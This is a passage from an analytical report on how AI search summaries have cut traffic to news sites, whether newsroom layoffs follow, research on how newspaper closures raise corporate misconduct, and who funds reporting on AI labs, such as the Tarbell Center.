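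The calculation is only an illustration, because searches that trigger Overviews differ from the rest. Pew found an Overview on 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of those with ten words or more, but on just 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types a newspaper's name will probably click through to it whatever else Google shows, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked on anything even before Overviews existed. Part of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates could therefore predate Overviews, and adding Overviews to other searches might not produce the same gap. The click rates also cover the web in general, and only about 5% of Overviews linked to a news site, about the same share as for ordinary results.

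In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same records to address some of this. Their statistical model accounted for search length, whether the search was a question, and differences in how often people click. The gap remained, although it narrowed slightly as searches got longer. They still did not call Overviews the cause, because they had only observed people's behavior.

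Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen avoided this problem by running an experiment that randomly assigned who would see Overviews. According to the trade site PPC Land, 1,065 desktop Chrome users took part. When an Overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on adverts stayed flat, so publishers bore the loss and Google's advertising apparently did not. The readers who still clicked were no keener than others and spent about as long on the sites, according to *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary from the Indian School of Business, Agarwal's employer. People who saw Overviews were also no more satisfied with their searches.

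Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's own study of Wikipedia found a far smaller effect. Google made Overviews standard for American users in May 2024 but did not make them standard in Germany or France that year. The pair compared monthly visits from search engines to the English and German versions of roughly half a million articles, and to the English and French versions of a similar number. After the American launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. The drop amounts to about 100 million visits a month.

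The two results are more compatible than they seem, because Agarwal and Sen measured the loss on searches that showed an Overview, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured it across all searches, including those by the roughly 60% of English Wikipedia's readers who live outside the United States. If an Overview cuts clicks by 40% but appears on only one in eight of the searches that might lead to a site, the site loses 5% of its search visits. Agarwal and Sen's experiment lasted two weeks and may have attracted unusually knowledgeable volunteers, so 40% could be too high for the general public. But both studies found a loss, and a randomised experiment and a comparison across languages have quite different weaknesses. Overviews do take clicks from websites, and the total loss depends mostly on how often Google shows them.

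### How far news traffic has fallen

Those studies don't measure how much traffic news sites have lost. Chartbeat, a company that counts visits for publishers, has the broadest data. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives Chartbeat's figures for more than 2,500 news sites, along with a survey in which 280 media leaders expected search visits to fall by a further 43% within three years. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) breaks down Chartbeat's data by publisher size. Reeves's *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (2026) describes a study of eight large British publishing groups that the Association of Online Publishers (AOP) commissioned. Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026) uses American data from the analytics company Similarweb that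 cover a longer period.

| Reported by | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Google search visits to more than 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
| Axios | Search visits to small publishers | Two years | −60% |
| Axios | Search visits to medium-sized publishers | Two years | −47% |
| Axios | Search visits to large publishers | Two years | −22% |
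| Axios | All page views, publishers of every kind | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |
| Reeves | Google search visits to eight British groups | First to second quarter of 2025 | −7.1% |
| Flynn and Fischer | All American visits to top news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |

Several of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Flynn and Fischer's series falls from about 68 million visits to 47.6 million, but it starts in the month of a presidential election, when far more people than usual were reading the news. Some of that fall would have happened without chatbots, so comparing one August with another would be fairer.

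The AOP reached its prediction that Google visits will halve by the third quarter of 2027 by assuming that one quarterly fall of 7.1% would repeat nine times. The prediction may turn out to be right, but one quarter's fall is weak evidence for it, because a drop from winter to spring could be seasonal. The AOP also represents publishers, who want regulators to act against Google.

The strongest evidence against a collapse is that total page views fell by only 6%, which Axios describes as normal for a year without a big election. Search visits fell by a third, but more people came through home pages, apps, email and links between articles, which kept the overall fall small. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of page views from external links. The 6% average covers all kinds of publishers, though, and stops at the end of 2025, while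 Flynn and Fischer's series covers another eight months of AI search. Sulzberger cites a steeper fall, averaging more than 45% over four years, at the largest newspapers tracked by Comscore, another measurement company.

The timing supports part of the case against Google. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 newspaper sites and found that visits from search held steady for a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They began to fall only after Google's AI Overviews arrived in May 2024. But Google also changed how it ranks pages that August, which could also explain the drop. Direct visits, from people who type in a newspaper's address or open a bookmark, had been declining since before Overviews existed. Overviews can't easily explain that decline. Some of these readers may have been asking ChatGPT instead, or may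 have been tired of the news.

Publishers can tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, and about three-quarters of the newspapers in the sample had done so. Zhao and Berman estimate that those sites then lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks, perhaps because chatbots mentioned them less often and readers forgot about them. The estimate becomes statistically uncertain after about 20 weeks, and some publishers later let the crawlers back in, but telling crawlers to stay away at least doesn't seem to bring readers back.

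### From lost visits to lost jobs

Very little of this research tracks revenue. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports two severe cases. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Both were small sites that depended on visitors from search, and the explanation for Stereogum's loss is its own. A newspaper with a million subscribers would lose a much smaller share of its income from the same fall in clicks.

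News organisations were also shrinking long before AI could have affected their income. Sulzberger quotes estimates that the United States has lost 75% of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers in two decades, and that newspapers' advertising income has dropped by 80%. He says that the number of journalists doing the most expensive work, such as investigating misconduct, has fallen even faster. The internet, smartphones and social media caused most of this decline, though AI could still put a weak newspaper out of business.

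Layoffs have not risen in step with AI search either. Tobitt (2026), in *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*, puts job cuts in British and American journalism at about 6,000 in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. The highest total, in 2023, came before Overviews. The tally excludes posts that newspapers quietly leave empty, and 2026 may well turn out worse. By June the BBC alone was planning to cut about 2,000 jobs, though the number in its news division was unknown. Journalism jobs disappear for many reasons, however, and the BBC depends less on clicks because British households fund most of its domestic services through a licence fee.

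Business Insider is the clearest case of a newsroom shrinking because of lost traffic. In December 2026 it announced plans to cut about 25% of staff across the whole company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). It had already cut 21% in May 2025, when its chief executive at the time warned that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. Without any hiring in between, those two rounds would leave about 59 of every 100 jobs. Katz (2026), in *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*, counts the December cuts as the third round of 2026 alone. In a memo published by Roush (2026) in *Business Insider layoffs*, the new chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social platforms had become less reliable and that "AI answers more and more questions directly".

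Future, a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites, gave staff a similar explanation for its second round of cuts that year. Its chief executive blamed changes "primarily driven by the decline in search", Tobitt (2026) reported in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews*. The British audience of Tom's Guide, one of its technology sites, had fallen 55% from its level before Overviews launched. Future had already cut 45 editorial jobs in January, mainly at its technology titles.

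Other employers' reasons are less clear. Reach, which owns the *Mirror*, the *Express* and dozens of local titles in Britain, planned in September to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60, a net loss of about 160. It was moving away from chasing page views, which had fallen that year, according to *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt, 2026). But it closed three local sites because rivals were stronger in those places. *The Telegraph* announced up to 100 job cuts in October and attributed them to its ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business, according to *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026). If AI led to these cuts, it was because the employer wanted to use it, not because of lost clicks.

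Executives also have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in cuts, since blaming an industry-wide change is easier than admitting to a bad strategy. Baesler, who took over in June, had an incentive to call his predecessor's model out of date. But Business Insider had warned about its dependence on traffic before he arrived, which makes his explanation more believable than most. Lost search traffic probably caused a good part of the cuts at Business Insider and Future, but nobody has separated AI's share from other causes across the industry as a whole.

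A publisher that loses money to AI might still protect its investigations. Baesler's memo lists original reporting first among the things that hold their value when AI can answer simple questions. Reach also promised more original content, and the executives in the survey published by Oxford said they would focus on it too. This makes commercial sense because AI can summarise a press conference but not a secret contract that no reporter has obtained yet.

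Zhao and Berman's hiring data offer some support. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' job adverts after ChatGPT appeared, with no sudden drop. But that share can rise while the total number of adverts falls, and their main study period ends in May 2024, just as Overviews arrived. "Original reporting" also includes both a newsletter scoop about a hedge fund, which takes two days and pleases subscribers, and an eighteen-month investigation of one company's internal memos, which is far riskier to fund. A publisher that has just lost a quarter of its staff may value that kind of investigation and still not fund it.

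### Who employs the people who investigate labs

The outlets that published the main stories about AI labs are not much like Tom's Guide. The table gives each outlet's main sources of income and a rough judgement of how much a fall in search visits would hurt it.

| Outlet | Work on AI labs | Main income | Likely harm from fewer search visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | OpenAI's exit agreements | Advertising, with reader contributions and some grants | High |
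| Reuters | Meta's chatbot rules | News sold to other media and to financial customers | Low at first, more if its newspaper clients fail |
| *The New Yorker* | Colleagues' evidence about Altman | Subscriptions and advertising | Moderate, mostly through fewer new subscribers |
| Axios | Staff fears about unreleased models | Advertising and newsletter sponsorship, with some paid subscriptions | Moderate, since many readers come by email |
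| *The Wall Street Journal* | Altman's investments, Meta's chatbots and teenagers | Subscriptions and advertising | Moderate, as for *The New Yorker* |
| *The New York Times* | The "Right to Warn" group at OpenAI | Subscriptions and advertising | Moderate, as for *The New Yorker* |

Of these outlets, only Vox relies heavily on advertising that brings in less money when fewer readers click through. Some other reporting on AI is funded by philanthropy, which doesn't depend on clicks. Most of these outlets are also large, and large publishers lost 22% of their search visits over two years, compared with 60% for small ones. A general fall in news traffic is therefore a poor guide to how much money is available for investigating OpenAI.

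An outlet with loyal subscribers or news agency contracts can still end up employing fewer reporters, though. *The Washington Post* sells subscriptions and has a long record of investigations, but in February 2026 it proposed to cut a third of its workforce. Tobitt also lists layoffs that year at *The Wall Street Journal* and at Vox Media, Vox's parent company. The Associated Press, which sells news to other outlets much as Reuters does, shed 60 editorial staff. These cuts don't show that AI was responsible.

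*The New York Times* seems to be in much better shape. Sulzberger says it emerged stronger from the collapse of its print business, and it could afford to spend more than $20 million on its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Still, healthy revenue in 2026 is weak evidence about revenue in 2030, because AI search could take years to reduce a subscription newspaper's income. Existing readers renew, so income holds up for a while, even as fewer new readers find the newspaper through Google and decide to pay for it.

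### Whether there are fewer AI reporters

Income matters here only as a proxy for how many people investigate AI labs and how much time they have. Tarbell's estimate of about 20 full-time AI journalists is one person's figure for one moment, so it suggests how small the field is but can't show whether it's growing. Layoff totals don't help much either, because they count the jobs an employer cut but don't show what those people wrote about. The *Post*'s one-third cut covers the entire business, so it could include several AI reporters or none.

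There are signs that coverage of AI is growing, but not necessarily scrutiny of it. While cutting a quarter of its staff, Business Insider listed AI Insider and Legal AI Insider among the first seven of its new specialist franchises, each built around named journalists. It also planned a more expensive subscription with scoops about technology, media and finance. This fits Tarbell's view that AI is one of the few subjects newsrooms want to expand. But lawyers who pay for news about legal AI mostly want to know which software to buy, and a reporter might serve them well without ever interviewing unhappy researchers at OpenAI.

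The cuts at Future show the opposite problem. All six people who worked on its site Android Central lost their jobs, according to a report in The Verge that Tobitt cites. A count of technology journalists would fall by six, but the site mainly covers phones and gadgets, so the loss of its staff probably did little to reduce what the public learns about how AI labs behave.

Investigations have kept coming, and two of the four main ones appeared in 2026, after two years of falling search traffic. This is somewhat reassuring, but published stories reflect decisions editors made much earlier. Farrow and Marantz's article came out in April 2026 after a year and a half of work, so an editor must have approved it in about late 2024. If an editor rejected a similar proposal this autumn, readers would not notice the gap before 2028.

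None of this establishes that reporting on AI labs is shrinking, but a small change could shrink it. The field has about 20 full-time reporters, so if one newspaper moved two of them to other subjects, the total would fall by a tenth. That loss would not appear in industry-wide figures for traffic or layoffs.

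## What companies do when reporters leave

If a newspaper moved two of those reporters to other subjects, the public would lose the stories they would have written. It might also lose their deterrent effect, because managers who expect a reporter to find out what they are doing may behave better. Deterrence is hard to see because it prevents conduct that reporters might otherwise have uncovered. If Larkfield's chief executive had postponed the launch for fear of a story, nobody would have known that reporters had made a difference.

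No study seems to have examined whether AI labs behave worse when fewer reporters cover them. The best evidence on whether reporters deter misconduct comes from American towns that lost a newspaper. Research into who first exposes corporate fraud is the best evidence on whether they uncover it.

### Factories that lost their local newspaper

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied law-breaking by large companies after 33 American daily newspapers closed between 2003 and 2015, affecting 45 counties. They used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties of $5,000 or more, and examined those that 44 federal agencies imposed from 2000 to 2017. Their sample included 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, shops and refineries, belonging to 1,383 listed companies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety.

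The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Penalties rise and fall for many reasons besides a closure, so comparing them before and after one would not be enough to show its effect.

| | Violations in the three years before | Violations in the three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 factories whose local newspaper closed | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| 100 factories whose local newspaper survived | 18 | 21 | +3 |

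Violations rose by six at the factories that lost their newspaper. But they also rose by three at the other factories, perhaps because inspectors had become stricter everywhere, so only the extra three count as the effect of the closure. The method assumes that violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no newspaper had closed, even if the groups started at different levels.

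Heese and colleagues compared each facility in a place that lost its newspaper with facilities in places that kept theirs, including others owned by the same company. They also controlled for differences between states in each year. After a newspaper closed, violations at the affected facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

Those two figures may both reflect one change, in which more facilities broke the law but the penalties were no larger than before. The researchers instead take the gap between the figures to mean that the violations became more serious. They put penalties on a logarithmic scale, adding one dollar to each facility's yearly total to keep the zeros in, and at least 90% of the totals were zero. On that scale, going from no penalty to a typical one of $15,000 is an increase of about 9.6, so an extra 1.6 typical penalties a year for every 100 facilities would produce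 the whole 15.2%. The same arithmetic for the number of violations gives a similar result, about 1.5 extra per 100 facilities. That would still be a considerable increase, because only between 5 and 10 facilities in 100 had a violation in an average year.

Several results count against the possibility that economic decline both closed the newspapers and led factories to cut spending on safety. The two groups of facilities had followed similar paths before the closures. The increase came mainly from counties with a single local newspaper, and from large companies and those that local newspapers often wrote about, whereas a declining economy should have affected obscure companies too.

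Another of their tests is less convincing. It used the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away classified advertising, as a reason for newspapers to close that had nothing to do with factories. But Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point, too little to support a firm conclusion.

### Misconduct that nobody records

The researchers could count only the violations that an agency detected. If a newspaper had also been helping agencies find misconduct, its closure would hide some of the increase. Suppose factories break the rules 100 times a year and inspectors catch half, or 50 violations. After the newspaper closes, the factories break the rules 120 times, but inspectors catch only 45%, or 54. Recorded violations rise by 8%, although actual violations have risen by 20%. Heese and colleagues therefore call their estimate a likely lower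 bound.

The records could also mislead in the other direction if agencies inspected more often after a closure. The researchers checked this for the federal workplace safety agency and found no significant change in its inspections.

Their evidence on pollution avoids much of the problem. Factories must report even legal toxic emissions, so the figures don't depend on inspectors catching violations. At 862 facilities in the sample, emissions rose by about 18.3% after a local newspaper closed. Campa (2018) had already found in *Press and leaks* that factories near more newspapers emitted less toxic waste.

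Heese explained the likely mechanism to Good Jobs First, which compiles Violation Tracker. When a newspaper closes, fewer people are likely to hear about a company's misconduct, so it does less damage to the company's reputation. He told Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, that he had started out sceptical because local newspapers depend on local companies for advertising, and because he thought social media or nonprofit groups might do the same job. His doubt about advertising was reasonable, since some newspapers have gone easy on a big local employer, but on average newspaper closures still affected how companies behaved.

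### Town halls and financial advisers

Lenders also seem to charge local governments more than they otherwise would after a newspaper closes. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, examined the interest that local governments paid on their bonds after 204 American counties lost a newspaper or saw it stop publishing daily. Average interest on new bonds in those counties fell from 4.05% to 3.56%, because interest rates were falling everywhere. In similar counties that kept their newspapers, it fell further, from 4.06% to 3.53%. The first group therefore paid 4.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than the comparison would predict.

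In more detailed estimates, the increase was 5 to 11 basis points. Ten basis points add about $650,000 to the cost of an average bond issue. Gao and colleagues also found the effect when they compared each county with a neighbour of similar population, so a regional slump is unlikely to explain it.

This evidence does not depend on anyone catching officials, because lenders can charge more without proof of misconduct. Lenders may charge part of the extra interest because they know less about the local government. But after a closure, local governments also employed about four more people per 1,000 residents and ran larger deficits, which suggests that officials became less careful with money.

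Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood found that federal corruption charges also rose, by 6.9%, in court districts that lost a major daily newspaper, according to George Mason University (2024). They found that the 352 online news sites they tracked made no difference to the number of charges. As with the factories, the figures include only the people who were caught.

*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025), the strongest newer study, followed 946,717 individual financial advisers through 247 newspaper closures. In a normal year, about 0.72% of advisers had a recorded case of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a dismissal after allegations. After a closure, the chance rose by about 19%. When the researchers compared advisers only with those in economically similar counties within 75 miles, the increase was about 8%. The smaller estimate is safer because nearby counties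 share more economic ups and downs.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the increase arose only because investors had become better at spotting misconduct. It was about as large near the offices of the industry's regulator as far from them, and it included cases that customers had not started, so a real change in behaviour is more likely. Advisers who misbehaved also became less likely to leave their jobs afterwards. Losing the newspaper mattered even though anyone could look up an adviser's disciplinary record in a free public database. Likewise, a law requiring AI labs to publish reports may achieve little if nobody reads them and tells other people.

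Some evidence suggests that people adapt. *Not with a bang, but with a whimper*, a paper presented at a conference in July 2026, found that financial analysts' forecasts for nearby companies became less accurate after a newspaper closed, but only for the first two forecasts. Analysts, unlike most residents, have a professional reason to find another source quickly. Heese told Good Jobs First that a later study of his found companies obeyed the law better as local social media activity increased.

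These studies cover different kinds of conduct and mostly agree, so they are hard to dismiss altogether. Their exact percentages are less certain. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

### Who discovers corporate fraud

Studies of newspaper closures show what happens without a newspaper, but not how often its reporters had found wrongdoing. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined press coverage of frauds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had confirmed. Of 263 cases between 1987 and 2002, the press alleged wrongdoing in 75 (29%) before the company or the SEC announced anything, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007).

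Most of those stories repeated allegations already made by an analyst or in a lawsuit. Reporters did original work, mainly using non-public sources, in just over 10% of all the cases. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a story contained new information and hardly moved otherwise.

Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, wrote five of the 75 stories, and no other reporter in the study wrote more than one. He found one of his by calling the number in an advert for cheap computer equipment. The number belonged to a company that was quietly closing part of its business while telling the public it was doing well. If the *Chronicle* had given Greenberg a different job, the national total could have fallen by almost 7%. This is a reason to worry about a field as small as reporting on AI labs.

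Miller's sample leaves out frauds that the SEC never pursued, even if a reporter exposed them. It also leaves out stories that accused honest companies. An SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, so some cases may be in the sample only because a reporter found them.

Dyck and colleagues credited the media with 13% of fraud exposures, behind employees but ahead of auditors. They calculated these percentages without 64 of the 216 frauds, which came to light through the company's own management or board. The 13% is close to Miller's figure for original reporting, though the two studies cover some of the same years and probably some of the same frauds.

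Incentives help to explain the shares. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than their colleagues to find a better job. In health care, where employees can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. People with inside information were generally more likely to expose a fraud, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the largest cases. Outsiders seem to find it worthwhile to gather the facts when the story is big enough.

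These shares can't show how much reporters deter fraud. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no frauds that someone considered but didn't commit. If reporters deterred every company from fraud, they would have none to expose, and their share would be zero.

A large newspaper can expose a scandal in a place it rarely covers, but officials there have little reason to expect it, so the risk of exposure does little to deter them. Bell, a city near Los Angeles, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. In 2010, reporters from the *Los Angeles Times* found that the town manager was earning $787,637 a year, while the typical household had about $30,000. Gao and colleagues recount that residents had long wondered how their officials could live so well, but had failed to interest the media. The story led to criminal charges against eight officials within two months, by which time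 they had allegedly taken $5.5 million.

Publicity can also matter when someone other than a reporter makes the discovery. In 2005 the finance professor Erik Lie showed that many companies had been backdating share options, which made executives' pay more valuable. *The Wall Street Journal* built a prize-winning investigation on his work (University of Iowa, 2021). Academics may be able to find patterns like this in place of reporters, but they would still need somebody to tell the public which companies were involved.

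### Whether AI labs would behave the same way

Many outlets cover OpenAI, so no single closure could end that coverage. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect on a county's borrowing costs when it lost one of many newspapers. More than 130 American newspapers closed in the year before Northwestern University's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) appeared, but probably few of them had a reporter covering AI labs. Data centres are an exception. If a lab burns gas beside a small town to power its computers, its facility is much like the ones Heese studied, and the local newspaper may be the only outlet that sends anyone to the planning meeting.

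Coverage of the labs' managers is more likely to shrink gradually than to stop suddenly. Heese and colleagues repeated their analysis with 121 milder events, in which newspapers merged, went from daily to weekly or moved entirely online, and found a smaller effect. This suggests that a modest loss of AI reporters would do less harm than the study's main figures imply.

Still, counting the outlets that mention OpenAI overstates how closely reporters watch it. Fifty websites can report a model launch without any of them noticing a clause in an exit agreement. If only a few reporters have the time, technical knowledge and insiders' trust to investigate a lab, it is more like a company in a county with three newspapers than the volume of coverage suggests.

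A study that counted penalties would also miss much of what worries people about labs. For example, Leike complained that OpenAI's superalignment team struggled to get enough computing power, but an agency couldn't obviously fine OpenAI for that. The results on toxic emissions are more useful here because they include legal conduct.

*When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that companies exaggerated their environmental record more after local newspapers closed. This is quite similar to a lab overstating how carefully it tests its models. The effect was strongest at large companies with good reputations, so a lab's good reputation doesn't guarantee that it would stay honest without scrutiny.

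The typical penalty in Heese's sample was about $15,000, which a large company would barely notice, so fear of bad publicity probably accounted for much of the deterrence. Publicity may matter more to labs than to factories, because labs depend on researchers whom rivals are eager to hire and on the goodwill of governments that could restrict them. OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements is consistent with this.

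Earlier research on publicity is mixed, however. Heese and colleagues cite one study in which Russian companies improved how they were run after critical coverage in British and American newspapers, and another in which companies did not change executives' pay after critical coverage. A lab racing a rival also has far more to gain from a risky launch than a factory manager has from skipping a safety check, so it might accept a week of bad press.

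Fear of exposure can also make people leave less evidence rather than behave better. For example, OpenAI employees reportedly avoided the chat channel about Helion.

Labs would probably behave somewhat worse if investigative coverage thinned out, but nobody can estimate how much worse from a study of factories. It is easier to predict that less would be discovered, at least about matters such as what managers knew, which few other outsiders can find out. Deterrence could weaken sooner. Financial advisers' misconduct rose in the year a newspaper closed and was highest two years later. A lab's press office would probably notice within months that a reporter had stopped calling, long before readers could notice that an investigation had never appeared.

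## Who pays for AI reporting, and whether it is independent

A reporter deters a lab only if readers and officials believe what she publishes, and some of them will want to know who pays her. Some news publishers are suing the labs, others sell articles to them, and donors who worry about AI pay the salaries of a growing number of reporters. The fourth test, independence from the subject's money, leaves out reporters who depend on the subject's critics.

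### The case against the press

AI coverage could give the public a distorted picture of the industry even if every story were accurate, so its critics don't need to show that anybody lied. A reporter on the AI beat can choose from dozens of possible stories each week. If her employer is suing a lab, a donor who fears human extinction pays her salary, and her readers prefer bad news, each of these may make her slightly more likely to choose a damaging story, even if nobody tells her to.

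Readers reward bad news, though not by much. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%, for example from 1,000 clicks to about 1,023. Excitement attracts readers too. But the uncritical coverage that the Reuters Institute described is hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against AI companies. Coverage may well be too alarmed about what a model could do one day while accepting too readily what its maker says it does now.

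*The New York Times* has a more direct interest, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which produces *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, sued the same two companies in June 2024, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI calls its training fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence, and accuses the *Times* of seeking an "undeserved payday". A win could bring publishers damages and a stronger position in licensing talks. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so damages for 10,000 articles could range from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.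 In 2025 Anthropic settled a suit over pirated books for about $3,000 a book. At that rate, 10,000 articles would bring $30 million, not much more than the *Times* has already spent on its case. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*, a 2026 commentary, describes the *Times* case as still in discovery, with more than 20 million ChatGPT logs under review and no ruling yet on the main question.

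The suit gives the *Times* an obvious reason to run stories about labs copying articles. It gives the paper much less reason to investigate safety, since the copyright question doesn't depend on whether OpenAI tests its models properly or whether Altman is honest. The suit could still create ill feeling on both sides, and a lab may be slower to answer reporters from a newspaper it is fighting in court.

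### The Tarbell Center and the NBC story

The donor argument is mostly about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit that estimated that only about 20 journalists cover AI full-time. Founded in 2022, it trains journalists for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and NBC News. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

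In October 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*. The story reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the subpoenas were far too broad and looked like intimidation. One of the nonprofits was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI and had funded Tarbell.

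Tani (2025) reported in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the story's author. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told him that a strict firewall separated the centre's funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directed coverage, assignments or angles. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings.

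OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers about the funding in the first version of its story. But the complaint did not weaken the story. Tani reports that OpenAI objected to the funding and not to the reporting, and other outlets with no known link to Tarbell were covering the same dispute. Five days before NBC's story, Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) described how Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the tiny nonprofit Encode, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* credits the *San Francisco Standard* with a report on the subpoenas. The public would have heard about the subpoenas without Tarbell, though perhaps not about as many of the groups.

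The Future of Life Institute provides a small share of Tarbell's income. A grants database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022, including $150,000, or 0.6%, from the institute. That would pay a fellow for a year, but losing it would have little effect on Tarbell.

Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million, or 89% of Tarbell's recorded income. The foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Another 8% came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, so 97% of Tarbell's recorded income can be traced to people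 who have had a stake in one of the labs its fellows cover. A reader might reasonably worry more that fellows will go easy on Anthropic than that they will be unfair to its rival OpenAI.

There is little sign of that so far. Tani writes that fellows have produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, even though he thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters from a group with a view on the subject. Semafor itself once had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

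The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it did not compare those articles with the work of other AI reporters, who also write about deepfakes, cheating, data centres' power use and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The review therefore doesn't show how far the fellows' choice of subjects reflected the donors' wishes rather than the news. A better study would compare fellows' stories with those by staff on the same beat in the same newsrooms, including which labs each group criticised.

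Tarbell also publishes opinions. In November 2026 the editor of its newsletter, *Transformer*, called for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, according to ifeng's *Anthropic investor revealed to have funded New York Times columnist* (2026), a Chinese report relaying an article from the American website ZeroHedge. Tarbell can hardly claim to have no view on the industry, even if the firewall around its fellows is sound.

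### How many reporters donors could pay for

In October 2026 Tarbell said it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). In the previous four years it had committed only about $400,000 in grants, mostly between $1,000 and $20,000 each (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The new grants will mostly run from $50,000 to $500,000. Tarbell's priorities include accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, their lobbying and AI incidents, but also explainers and AI's potential benefits (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

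If a reporter costs $150,000 a year, $10 million would pay for about 33 reporters for two years, which is more than Tarbell's estimate of the number of full-time AI journalists in the world. In practice the money will support far fewer investigators. The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, and $250,000 went to an existing team covering power and influence at NPR, the American public radio network. A good talk show may help people understand AI, but it won't necessarily do investigative work such as examining companies' incorporation papers.

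The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting and has no connection with the Pulitzer Prizes, runs the AI Accountability Network. The network supports small groups of journalists around the world, mostly to investigate how governments and companies use AI in areas such as policing and welfare. The journalists usually start with public contracts, official data or people affected by an algorithm. Their work can establish what a system did to people but is less likely to uncover what managers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind knew.

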